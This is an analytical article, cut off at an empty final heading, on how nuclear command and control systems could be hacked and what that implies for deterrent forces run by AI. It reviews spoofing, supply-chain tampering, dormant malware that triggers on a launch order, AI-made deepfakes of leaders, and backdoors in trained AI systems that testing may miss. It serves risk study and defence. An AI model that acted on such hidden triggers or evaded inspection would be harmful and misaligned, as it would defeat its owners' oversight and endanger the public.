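# Hacking nuclear command and control as a precedent for compromised AI deterrents

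## Background: nuclear command, retaliation and forces run by AI

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, command posts, links and procedures through which a country's leaders learn of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. Much of it runs on computers, and since about 2016 researchers have studied what would happen to nuclear deterrence if an enemy secretly got into those computers and could blind, mislead or disable them. Armed forces are now handing more of their sensing, planning and fighting to artificial intelligence, and a country that one day relies on such forces to deter attack will have to ask whether a rival has tampered with them. Few people have written about this newer problem directly, so most answers have to be inferred from research on the nuclear case.

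### How a nuclear order travels

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, divide nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into four parts: sensors that warn of an attack, command hubs from which national leaders can order a launch, the nuclear forces themselves, and the communications networks that connect the other three. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, divide the American system the same way and say it has more than 250 separate components.

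If a rival launches long-range missiles at the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack; to Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Within minutes, warning teams report how confident they are that the attack is real. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, puts the first radar detection of the missiles in mid-flight at roughly ten minutes after launch. Using both satellites and radars is officially called "dual phenomenology", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The two sources are independent and rely on different physical principles, so a fault peculiar to one kind of sensor should not be mistaken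 for an attack.

If officers find the warning credible, they bring senior officials and then the president into an emergency conference, where the head of Strategic Command explains the options for striking back. A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared strike plans. To order a strike, the president confirms their identity with a code on a card called the "biscuit". This code does not unlock any weapons. The command center then turns the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. Sending it takes about a minute.

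Launch crews open a safe and compare the codes in the message with those on a sealed card. Five crews of two officers share control of each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. The officers turn their keys at the set time. Each crew's turn counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. According to Knight-Boyle, these missiles could fire two minutes after the order arrives, and submarines would be ready to fire in about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

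All of this may have to happen very fast. Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), and missiles from submarines close to the coast perhaps half that. A president who wanted to fire before the attack landed would have less than ten minutes to decide. The president could also wait, since submarines may well survive and airborne command posts are meant to take over if the enemy destroys the ones on the ground.

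Hardly anyone in this chain directly sees the events they are acting on. The president relies on other people's reading of sensor data, and the crews act on a 150-character message. Knight-Boyle points out that officers in an underground launch center have effectively no way to judge why an order was given or whether it is lawful. They trust the message because it passes authentication. Gartzke and Lindsay write that an intruder might therefore try to blind the sensors, insert false commands, block real ones, corrupt data crossing the network, or interfere with the launch and guidance of the missiles.

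### Always and never

Any nuclear command and control system has to meet two demands. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and they must never go off by accident or without that authority. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this the "always-never dilemma", because many measures that help with one demand create risks for the other. They add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons more tightly than any other weapon, and note that some steps to meet it make the dilemma worse.

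The voting rule in the missile fields is a compromise of this kind. A launch needs votes from two of the five crews, which makes it harder for one rogue crew to start a war but still allows a launch if the other three crews, six of the ten officers, refuse.

Predelegation, giving lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, leans much further towards "always". President Eisenhower authorized it in 1957 for cases when there was no time to get the president's decision. It protects against an enemy who kills the leadership or cuts its communications. But it only works if the commander already holds everything needed to issue a valid order, and Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander could also issue an unauthorized order that looks genuine to everyone further down the chain of command.

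An intruder in NC3 could violate the "never" demand by forging an order or the "always" demand by blocking a real one. Deterrence depends on the "always" demand, which covers whether a country could still retaliate after an attack.

### Second strike, belief and brinkmanship

A second strike is nuclear retaliation after absorbing an enemy's first attack. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends more on the forces that can still strike back after an attack than on the size of the arsenal before it. People at the time tended to treat deterrence as a matter of matching Soviet bombers and rockets, but he pointed out that one outmoded bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles. Surviving missiles are also useless if no order can reach them. RAND's *Objectives of the United States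 Military Posture* applies the same test to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which must survive the attack it is supposed to deter.

Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation can be enough to deter a first strike. Let G be what an attacker would gain from the strike, L what it would lose to retaliation, and p its estimate of the chance of retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile only if G is greater than p × L. If L is a hundred times G (an invented figure, and probably a low one), a value of p above one in a hundred is enough to deter. This is why Gartzke and Lindsay can count even a small force as stabilizing, provided it has some chance of launching a few missiles.

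The p in that inequality is the attacker's belief, so a force in perfect order does not deter an enemy who is convinced that it is broken. The owner's belief matters too. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) sets out the standard worry that a state may have an incentive to launch first if it expects a first strike to wipe out its ability to respond. "Second-strike confidence" is how sure a state and its enemy are that the state's retaliation would work, and a loss of confidence on either side is dangerous.

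Gartzke and Lindsay argue that nuclear weapons steady relations between rivals less through terror than by helping them agree on how a war would turn out. In the theory of war they use, fighting can break out when two sides expect different results from it. Nuclear weapons narrow that gap because their owner can reveal them without losing much military advantage. An enemy who knows exactly how many missiles a country has still cannot stop every one, and one may be enough to destroy a capital. Soviet leaders, who were otherwise secretive, paraded missiles through Red Square and let foreign satellites observe their bases. A weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, as in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, where the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but has not yet told anyone. Gartzke and Lindsay concede that this openness has limits, since mobile forces are harder to track and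 count. A missile submarine, for example, is useful because the enemy knows that it exists but not where it is.

Mutual deterrence did not stop the superpowers from threatening each other. In a brinkmanship crisis, each side deliberately raises the risk of a war that neither wants, hoping the other will back down first. Strategists compare this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A leader cannot credibly threaten national suicide, but can put forces on alert or move ships, which makes an accident more likely and leaves the rival to decide how much more risk it can bear. Gartzke and Lindsay interpret the Berlin and Cuban crises this way. Neither government doubted the harm the other could do, and they competed over which would run the greater risk. This interpretation holds only if both governments are right about the harm.

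### Three different roles for AI

An AI-operated force is a military force in which AI systems, rather than people, do most of the sensing, planning or use of weapons. The examples now in service are partial. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) mentions Israel's "Gospel" system, which processes battlefield data and recommends actions, and Ukraine's use of AI in drone operations. Discussion of AI and deterrence often conflates three situations that raise different problems: AI inside NC3, AI used to attack NC3, and a deterrent operated by AI.

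Most of the policy debate is about AI inside NC3. Mishra and Reiner report that narrow AI tools already do supporting work there, such as detecting launches and predicting equipment failures. NORAD's Pathfinder program, for example, combines data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025), written in the same month by a retired US Air Force general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The two accounts seem incompatible, probably because they differ over what counts as AI and where NC3 ends. Mishra and Reiner include the rule-based software in missile-warning systems, while Shanahan is chiefly worried about newer models and about the intelligence systems next to NC3. A president could unknowingly rely on an assessment shaped by AI.

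Governments have responded by promising to keep people in charge of the decision. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service also cites the US defense act for 2025, in which Congress stated that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's order.

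AI can also help the attacker. Cortino and Murphy warn that it could disrupt orders or sensor data, and that AI-enabled cyberattacks on NC3 might lead the victim to blame the wrong country. Shanahan adds the risk of faked audio or video of political and military leaders. The victim need not use any AI. AI may make the break-in more likely or harder to spot, but the resulting situation is one the nuclear researchers have already studied.

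A precedent would be useful for a different kind of deterrent, one that AI operates. A country might count on uncrewed submarines, aircraft and drones to retaliate against an attack, with AI systems finding the targets, planning the strike and steering the weapons, whether nuclear or conventional. A human leader may still give the order, but if an enemy has corrupted the AI systems, the force may carry out the order, do nothing or do something else. A promise to keep a human in the loop is little help here, because the corruption affects what happens after the human decides. The closest historical relative is the Soviet "Dead Hand", which Feaver and Geers mention as a case of partly automatic retaliation. Soviet engineers designed it to send a launch order after the leadership had died, but the order would have gone to ordinary missiles.

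Nuclear command is the obvious precedent because in both cases the owner can control decisive force only through computers it cannot fully inspect. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and Shanahan writes that even the most comprehensive descriptions leave out a staggering number of other networks that feed into them or could. AI systems are even harder to inspect because engineers train them instead of writing out their behavior line by line, and ordinary testing may miss a backdoor, a hidden feature that makes a system misbehave when a particular signal appears. The comparison is an inference from the nuclear literature, not a finding in it, and it is incomplete. Nuclear command has people at several points who can question a strange order, and a warhead's power does not depend on the network that delivers the order. In a force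 run by AI, the suspect software may do the sensing, the planning and the work of the crew.

### Where the research began

Histories of the subject usually start with the film *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager hacks into NORAD and almost sets off a third world war. Ronald Reagan watched it and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. Vessey reportedly answered that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) takes the anecdote from Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*; Gartzke and Lindsay repeat it but qualify it with "allegedly".

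Reagan ordered reviews that led to National Security Decision Directive 145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). In it Reagan described telecommunications and computer systems as highly susceptible to interception and unauthorized electronic access by foreign states, and potentially by terrorists and criminals. Schneider and colleagues call the directive the first major warning about cyber operations and nuclear stability. That description is generous, because the declassified text deals with government information systems in general and never mentions nuclear weapons, though censors have removed at least one paragraph. The military had also raised the concern before Hollywood did. Gartzke and Lindsay quote an official history in which a task group of Strategic Air Command, then in charge of American bombers and land-based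 missiles, reported in 1979 that warning and communications systems were "fragile" and open to sabotage.

Old equipment gave some protection for a long time because most of it had no connection to the internet. Knight-Boyle expects that protection to shrink as the United States modernizes. Schneider and colleagues put the cost of the program to replace analog systems with digital ones, which began in 2017, at more than $77 billion. Gartzke and Lindsay wrote their paper for a Stanford workshop in March 2016, and it dealt more with deterrence theory than with equipment. In 2018 Chatham House, a research institute in London, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organization that works on nuclear security, published studies of the weapons systems themselves and the places where an intruder might get in.

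## What Chatham House and NTI found about hacking nuclear weapons systems

The Chatham House study, *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), came out first, in January 2018. Beyza Unal, who had worked on strategic analysis at NATO, and Patricia Lewis, who had directed the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, tried to list the places where an intruder might get into any part of a nuclear weapons system, from the factory to the submarine. They started from a chapter they had written for the institute in 2017 and added findings from a July 2017 meeting of specialists in nuclear weapons, computer security and AI. They did not test any equipment, but worked from government documents, press reports and earlier research. Most of what they write about NC3 concerns the United States, because other nuclear states publish very little.

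Chatham House and NTI conclude that an attacker could enter a nuclear weapons system by several routes, and that in peacetime the owner might not know whether this had happened. In a crisis, false data could lead to an unintended launch. Even without a launch, leaders could lose trust in weapons they were counting on.

### Thirteen places to break in

Unal and Lewis list thirteen vulnerable areas in no particular order. The table sorts them by what an intruder would gain, a grouping that Unal and Lewis do not use.

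| What an intruder would gain | Areas on the Chatham House list |
|---|---|
| Power to block, change or imitate orders | Links between command centers; links from command stations to missiles and their launch platforms; links between allied command centers |
| A false picture of events | Centers that gather and interpret intelligence; data that missiles send back to command centers |
| Missiles that miss | Targeting data loaded before launch; live targeting and navigation data from satellites; live targeting data from ground stations; weather data; position data for submarines and other launch platforms |
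| Access to weapons and equipment away from the front line | Computer systems used in transport; computer systems in laboratories and assembly plants; robotic and autonomous systems in the supporting infrastructure |

Five of the thirteen areas affect accuracy. A country could send its orders, launch on time and still fail to retaliate as planned because its missiles had bad data. An error of a few hundred meters matters a great deal in an attack on a buried missile silo but little in an attack on a city.

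Confirming satellite warnings with radar protects better against a faulty sensor than against an intruder who corrupts the communications that carry the readings. Unal and Lewis write that if an intruder compromised some of the early warning network's key points, it would at least cause a loss of confidence in this double check.

Unal and Lewis describe three things an intruder could do to information. Data manipulation means altering the information that missile systems and their operators receive. Cyber jamming means overwhelming a system so that it cannot function, as in a denial-of-service attack on a website. Spoofing means creating false information that appears to come from a legitimate source, without the receiver knowing. If the target were a message assigning a submarine its targets, manipulation would change the coordinates, jamming would stop the message from arriving, and spoofing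 would supply a message that no commander had sent. Unal and Lewis single out spoofing as the method that could hijack a leader's decision. With jamming, the receiver may at least notice that something is wrong.

### Tampered parts and dormant malware

An intruder can compromise a weapon before it enters service. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a component, program or dataset before its owner receives it. Private companies do much of the work on American and British nuclear weapons, and Unal and Lewis call this part of the system relatively ungoverned. Most countries buy computer chips on the world market. A tampered chip could leak data while appearing to work normally, corrupt the data that passes through it, or fail. Even a state as closed as North Korea buys parts abroad. Investigators found British, American and South Korean parts in the debris of a rocket it launched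 in 2012.

Ordinary business practices also make weapons systems more vulnerable. Software companies often keep backdoors in their products so that they can fix bugs, and attackers look for them. Military contracts specify digital parts that may be obsolete, or already compromised, before the weapon is finished. Companies that are hacked also have reasons to keep quiet, since the news could lower their share price, bring lawsuits and damage their reputation. A government may therefore never learn that a supplier's design has been compromised.

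In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ask an Expert* (2017), Des Browne, a former British defense secretary and the vice chair of NTI, listed the publicly known protections for nuclear systems: isolation from the public internet, redundant warning systems, and codes for arming and launching weapons. He added that nobody can give complete assurance for any computer-based system. Unal and Lewis go further and advise states to stop relying on isolation, the usual reason given for thinking nuclear systems are safe from hacking. Even a submerged submarine, which is about as isolated as a computer system can be, has to return to port, where maintenance workers may connect digital equipment to repair or test it.

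An attacker who gains access to an enemy's weapons and wants to disable them in wartime has good reason not to use that access in peacetime. Unal and Lewis describe malware that an intruder plants secretly and that activates only under certain conditions, such as the arrival of a launch order. The weapon could pass routine checks for years, because a check that does not reproduce the trigger will not activate the malware. The owner might discover it after days, after years or never. People normally trust a machine because it has always worked, but a weapon with this kind of malware could have the same record.

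### NTI's study group and the Pentagon finding behind it

NTI instead assembled senior people and asked for their judgment. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer 2018) reports on a study group that NTI set up in 2016. Page Stoutland was NTI's head of scientific and technical affairs, and Samantha Pitts-Kiefer was a director of its nuclear policy program. Browne chaired the group with Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator. Its members included Eugene Habiger, who had commanded American strategic nuclear forces, and academics such as Scott Sagan and Herb Lin. Of the 33 people listed, 13 held or had held positions at NTI.

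The group met twice. In September 2016 members agreed that the threat deserved concern and began to identify the systems and attacks that could do serious harm. In June 2017 they worked through four scenarios meant to represent the threats with the worst consequences. Members commented on a draft but did not necessarily endorse everything in it.

The group started largely from *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a study by the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. A task force of 24 members spent 18 months on the study and heard more than 50 briefings. The task force concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated and well-funded opponent who combined cyber operations with all its other military and intelligence resources.

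Some of the evidence came from exercises in which the Pentagon's red teams, playing the enemy, attacked American forces with few people, little time and tools anyone could download. They typically caused so much disruption that the exercise had to restart without the cyberattack. The task force asked its readers to imagine what an opponent with plenty of people, time and money could do.

The task force sorted attackers into six tiers. Those in tiers I and II mainly exploit known flaws, and those in tiers III and IV can discover new ones. Attackers in tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in otherwise well-protected systems. The task force placed only a few countries at this level, including the United States, China and Russia, and considered it impossible to defend against them completely.

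The task force's findings on nuclear weapons were narrower. The military regularly evaluated the deterrent for reliability and readiness, but nobody had assessed most of the systems from end to end against the best attackers, those in tiers V and VI. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the question, but only for land-based missiles. This did not show that the systems would fail. The task force expected American deterrence to remain viable into the foreseeable future, because the few states capable of such an attack had a great deal to lose and the United States could probably work out who was responsible for an attack on that scale. The first reason is somewhat circular, because fear of retaliation protects the nuclear forces only while the attacker believes that those forces, or some others, would work.

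In their foreword, the co-chairs of NTI's study group repeat the board's warning that commanders could lose trust in their information and in their ability to control their forces, but leave out the judgment that deterrence remained viable. They apply the warning to nuclear weapons, though the board wrote it about American forces in general, in a passage on guns, bombs, food and fuel. ClearanceJobs' *Cybersecurity News Round Up* (2013) names James Gosler as co-chair of the Pentagon task force. He later served in NTI's study group, so NTI's agreement with the board is not fully independent confirmation.

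### Four scenarios

**False warning.** In this scenario, screens at NORAD show many incoming missiles during a crisis with Russia. The president knows that intruders may have faked the warning but has no time to find out, and must either launch or risk losing a significant part of the American force. The intruders could have tampered with infrared sensors before they were delivered or fed false alerts into the warning computers. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer say this could "Absolutely" happen, because technical faults and misread sensor data have already caused similar alarms. They think the most plausible culprit is a non-state group or another third party. They do not explain why, but a state that faked its own attack could expect a real one in reply. They think a hostile state would be more likely to disrupt the warning system to hide a real missile attack.

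In one scenario, an attack cuts communications, so Russian commanders who receive an unlikely warning of American missiles cannot reach their American counterparts to ask about it. Similar attacks could cut off political leaders from military commanders, or operators from the weapons. Attackers might overload a network with traffic or jam satellites. A government that has misread events and cannot check them might then launch its weapons, or leaders might stop believing their orders would get through. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer rate the scenario plausible based on an accidental outage and attacks on civilian networks. An enemy trying to hamper conventional forces early in a war could also appear to be attacking the deterrent, because some satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

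**Tampered components.** Someone who has got past a supplier's background checks puts malicious code into a digital part of a nuclear weapon or its delivery system. The code could act at any time, including at the height of a crisis. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer add that a credible but false claim to have planted such code could damage confidence just as much. They think discovering malicious code is perhaps more likely, and most dangerous. Officials who found it would have to decide how to react without knowing what the enemy intended, how far the problem had spread or whether another attack would follow.

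Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer give no single verdict on how likely this scenario is. Secure factories make many of the key parts of nuclear weapons, but they think it unsafe to assume that NC3 components are immune to tampering. In the outcome they consider both the most extreme and the least likely, news of the tampering could encourage an enemy to strike or create use-or-lose pressure, the incentive to fire weapons early because they may soon be unusable.

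In the theft scenario, a cyberattack disables the locks and alarms at a base during political unrest in a European country that hosts American nuclear bombs. Thieves take at least one bomb, and the loss is discovered weeks later. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer write that the scenario should be of concern, which is weaker than their wording for false warning, and they cite past lapses in control at bases abroad as support.

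Under the same heading they mention a forged launch order, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear about nuclear hacking. They judge this less credible than the other scenarios, though they think the risk may grow. It may be less credible because a forger would have to get past both the codes and the two-crew vote in the American launch procedure, while someone who fakes a warning only has to mislead people who already have the authority to launch.

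### Why NTI tells owners to assume compromise

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer conclude that the US government must assume its digital systems, including nuclear weapons systems, may already be compromised. They credit the idea to a 2014 paper by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy who was also in the study group.

Chatham House and NTI give mostly mundane reasons why nuclear weapons systems could be hacked. Engineers occasionally upgrade weapons and delivery systems, and an upgrade may add new digital parts. Many of these parts come from factories without special security. Nuclear systems also depend on outside services that defense officials do not control, such as the electricity grid. An insider could introduce malware deliberately or by accident, and attackers keep getting more skilled.

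Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer present no evidence that anyone has compromised an American nuclear weapon, and they state that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. The assumption of compromise is a rule for planning when an owner cannot rule compromise out. It does not help the owner estimate how likely compromise is or decide which system to worry about first.

NTI also argues that technical measures alone cannot provide enough confidence, which is why many of its recommendations concern decision time and diplomacy. The owner of a system learns little from a clean inspection when the likely attacker is good at hiding malware. A short calculation, which is not NTI's and uses invented figures, illustrates this. Let c be the chance that a system contains hidden malware, and d the chance that an inspection would find any that is present. After an inspection that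 finds nothing, the remaining chance is c(1 − d)/(1 − cd). If c is 10 percent and inspectors would catch half of all cases, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5 percent. If they would catch only one case in ten, the chance falls only to about 9 percent.

The Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review, published earlier in 2018, acknowledged the cyber threat but described NC3 as "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reply that this could be true only of the moment when someone checked. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Officials have access to classified tests that the study group could not cite, but they also have a motive to sound confident, since admitting that the deterrent might not work would weaken it.

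The Defense Science Board was more hopeful than NTI about what engineering could achieve. It compared the cyber threat to German submarines in the Second World War, which the Allies contained but never eliminated. It thought the Pentagon could manage the risk similarly and keep a small, isolated part of its conventional forces working even under the most advanced attack. On this view, the owner can gain confidence in a few systems, at considerable expense, while giving up on certainty about the rest.

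NTI's reasons for suspicion would also apply to an AI-operated force, which would need upgrades, outside suppliers, electricity and trusted staff. Its owner would therefore have the same grounds for assuming that it might be compromised. This is an inference from the nuclear case that NTI did not make in 2018.

### What kind of evidence the two studies offer

Both studies combine public documents with expert judgment. They are useful for identifying what could go wrong, but neither contains a measured probability. Unal and Lewis call the likelihood of attempted attacks "relatively high and increasing", though succeeding is much harder than attempting. They later concede that the probabilities are hard to quantify and propose that governments describe threats, vulnerabilities and consequences in words instead.

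Unal and Lewis treat every route into the system equally because they reason that an attack through any one could compromise the whole system, and they leave ranking the routes to future research. NTI chose its scenarios for the severity of their consequences. Neither study therefore shows, for example, that supply-chain tampering is more likely than a false warning. NTI's remark about forged orders is one of the few comparisons of likelihood in either study.

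When Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer call a scenario plausible, they often mean that an accident has already produced something like it. Accidents are good evidence of what officers and leaders would face once false data had entered the system, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could put it there, since an attacker would have to get past security measures that a faulty chip does not.

Most of the evidence also concerns the United States. NTI limited its first phase to the United States and planned to look at other countries later. Unal and Lewis wanted a separate analysis for each country. They counted at least 18 scenarios with one aggressor and one defender among the nine nuclear-armed states, a figure that includes each state once in each role. There are 72 possible pairings of aggressor and defender, and public information covers very few of them well.

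The two institutes partly disagree about who would attack. Unal and Lewis see other states as the biggest threat, though they also worry about hackers working with organized crime. Two months later, Unal (2018) wrote in *Cyber Armageddon* that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would require "extraordinary state-level capabilities", including access to closed networks. The Defense Science Board likewise reserved the highest tiers for a few governments. But the scenario NTI is most confident about, the false warning, involves a non-state or third-party attacker. If these assessments are all right, the groups with the strongest motive to fake a nuclear attack are mostly unable to do it. That would make the scenario less likely than NTI's "Absolutely" suggests, unless a smaller state or a well-placed insider supplied the missing capability.

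The agreement between the two studies does not add much support for their findings, because they interpret the same small public record. Both rely on an earlier Chatham House study of nuclear near misses, which Lewis co-wrote, and both cite articles by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who campaigned on the subject.

### How NTI's view changed after 2018

In 2019, NTI began discussing the study group's findings with Russian experts in Moscow. NTI's *U.S.-Russia Cyber-Nuclear Weapons Dialogue* names a Russian research institute, the Institute for U.S. and Canadian Studies, as its partner. The dialogue continued online in 2020 and 2021, and its proposals appeared in NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), after Russia had invaded Ukraine. In *Support for Space Security and Stability* (2026), NTI asked nuclear-armed states to carry out "fail-safe" reviews of their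 own safeguards. Over the same years, NTI's account of how an attack might happen became much broader.

In 2018 Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer noted that many of the digital systems in the American arsenal were old. Two years later, Dumbacher and Stoutland (2020) examined their replacements in NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization*. They found that 41 of a sample of 46 programs were adding new or upgraded digital components. Nearly a quarter involved automation or machine learning. Cybersecurity work often lagged behind the purchase of the weapons. Dumbacher and Stoutland warned that if leaders could not trust the new systems, their high confidence in nuclear weapons would erode, and so would their adversaries'. The study drew on budget requests, official statements, press reports and interviews, and did not assess individual systems. Its count therefore indicates the arsenal's exposure through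 added digital technology, but not how many of the 41 programs an intruder could penetrate.

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (November 2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts for NTI about AI and other commercial technologies. In the 2018 scenarios, an attacker had to reach a sensor, a network, a component or a lock. Several of the experts thought this was no longer necessary, and one said, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it."

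An enemy could instead target what the president sees and hears. It could use social media, faked audio or video of trusted people, and corrupted data to provoke a mistaken retaliation or make a real attack look doubtful. It could also make the president doubt the "readiness, reliability, or loyalty" of parts of the American force. This extends NTI's earlier point about false claims of tampering, since the missiles and their software could be working perfectly. AI might also mislead a president without an enemy's involvement. One interviewee pointed out that a language model can instantly produce a detailed, polished briefing, and that a president might take the polish as a sign that experienced staff had already judged the contents.

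The other target is the people who operate nuclear weapons. Phones, apps and data brokers now hold a great deal of information about them, which an enemy could use to find them and send each one tailored messages through private accounts that nobody else monitors. Security screening looks for staff whose judgment or loyalty is already questionable, so it does little against an enemy who tries to distract, deceive or pressure thousands of reliable people at once. One interviewee described "digital decimation", attacks prepared over years that would cut a country's ability to retaliate by 10 percent or more when activated.

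These ideas also changed NTI's writing on human control. Its 2025 study grew out of a concern among its scientific advisers that keeping a "human in the loop" may be necessary but not sufficient, because the same technologies can corrupt the information the human relies on to decide.

Shaw and colleagues see more benefits in new technology than Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer did. Their interviewees often suggested that more sensors and better analysis could make attack warnings more reliable and false alarms rarer. One proposed safeguard is to have several different AI models vote, so that an error in one would not decide the result. Voting helps only if the models do not share the same flaw. That could be hard to ensure, because no large nuclear attack has ever happened and developers would have to train all of the models on artificial data.

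The 2025 study is weaker evidence than its confident tone suggests. Shaw and colleagues present a range of answers rather than a consensus, and they asked about emerging technologies, so they were likely to hear about new dangers. They do not show that the older routes into sensors, networks and components have become harder to use. One interviewee said China and Russia could create vulnerabilities in an enemy's networks as well as exploit existing ones, which is how the Defense Science Board had defined its top two tiers twelve years earlier.

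## How strong the evidence is that nuclear systems can be hacked

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer noted in 2018 that no cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system had been publicly disclosed, and none appears to have been disclosed since. Researchers who think such an attack is possible rely on other evidence, mainly accidents, sabotage of other targets and audits of American weapons. This evidence shows that nuclear systems sometimes fail in ways an attacker would like to cause and that a few governments can disrupt defended military equipment, but not that anyone could disable a major power's nuclear forces when it mattered.

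The lack of a disclosed attack proves little. Intruders and their victims both have reasons to keep quiet, and malware planted for use in a nuclear war would not have been triggered yet. But similar secrets have come out. A spy revealed CANOPY WING, an American program against Soviet command systems. The Stuxnet malware spread beyond the Iranian plant it was meant for, and reporters learned of an American effort against North Korean missiles. If states had often broken into each other's nuclear systems, a credible account would probably have surfaced by now.

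### Break-ins near the weapons

Intruders have broken into several organizations that build or support nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which designs and maintains American warheads, was breached in the 2020 SolarWinds attack, though RBC-Ukraine reports that the intruders reached only its business network. Hackers breached the NNSA again in 2025 through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. According to Quartz, they reportedly took nothing classified or sensitive. The National CIO Review's *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility* describes a related breach at the Kansas City plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. The attackers reportedly reached office computers but not the systems that control machinery.

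A more serious breach, of the Air Force's main cloud computing platform, Cloud One, came to light in November 2026. Oliveira (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship cloud computing platform*, reports that the hackers reached the control plane, the software that manages the rest of the platform, and that Cloud One held missile-defense data from radar stations around the world. An anonymous source in ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) calls the breach a minor nuisance that affected no classified or mission-critical systems. That source dates the break-in to early 2026, while Oliveira writes that the Air Force discovered it only in the previous month, during an upgrade. If both are right, the intruders went unnoticed for more than half a year.

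NTI's definition of a nuclear weapons system includes early warning, so a breach that exposed radar data comes close to counting as an attack on such a system. But nobody has publicly shown that the intruders took or altered that data, and missile defense is not the same as the warning system that alerts the president.

Outside the United States, the evidence is thinner and comes from interested parties. *Russia's Nuclear Arsenal Is Hiding Secrets. Here's What Newly Hacked Data Shows* (Khomenko, 2026), published by a Ukrainian outlet, describes documents that Ukrainian hackers and volunteers say they obtained in 2024. The documents concern a small project, worth about $120,000, to test software modules for systems connected to Russia's strategic nuclear forces. They name a commercial program that the developers used. That detail would help someone plan an attack, but stealing project documents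 does not show that hackers could control a missile.

All of these breaches are evidence about the early stages of an attack, when an intruder gathers information and gains initial access. To reach the weapons, the intruder would have to cross from an office network or a supplier into a separate and better-protected system, and no public account describes anyone doing that.

### Three accidents

In June 1980, American warning systems showed missiles heading for the United States. Officers recognized the alarm as false in the few minutes before the president would have had to order retaliation. A faulty computer chip had inserted stray digits into routine messages that should have reported zero missiles. The numbers on the screens changed erratically, and officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.

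The failure shows that a false attack can appear on commanders' screens even when every sensor is working, because the error can enter further along the chain. The false data was crude, which helped the officers recognize it. A competent attacker would send believable numbers, but would also have to deceive the people at the sensor stations or stop them from answering the phone. A convincing deception would therefore be harder to detect and harder to carry out than the accident suggests.

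The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 had a different cause. A new satellite warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines and reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five. An intruder who knew how Petrov thought could have faked hundreds of missiles. Of the three cases, this one best shows how much can depend on one person's judgment of whether a warning is plausible, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an American hacker could have entered the Soviet satellite network.

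In 2010, a computer hardware failure took 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming, about a ninth of the American land-based force, offline for nearly an hour. It was a common-mode failure, in which one flaw disables many supposedly separate systems at once, and it affected a whole squadron despite its five separate launch crews. The incident is more relevant to the ability to retaliate than the false alarms are, because it concerns weapons that might not respond. But the operators knew immediately that something was wrong. An attacker planning to disable the missiles in a war would have to make them appear normal until then.

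The frequency of accidents is a poor guide to the chance of a successful attack. Thousands of components fail over the decades, and people remember the few failures that nearly caused a disaster. Those failures, such as the 1980 chip failure, happened by chance, but an attacker has to cause a particular failure on a particular day.

### Sabotage by governments

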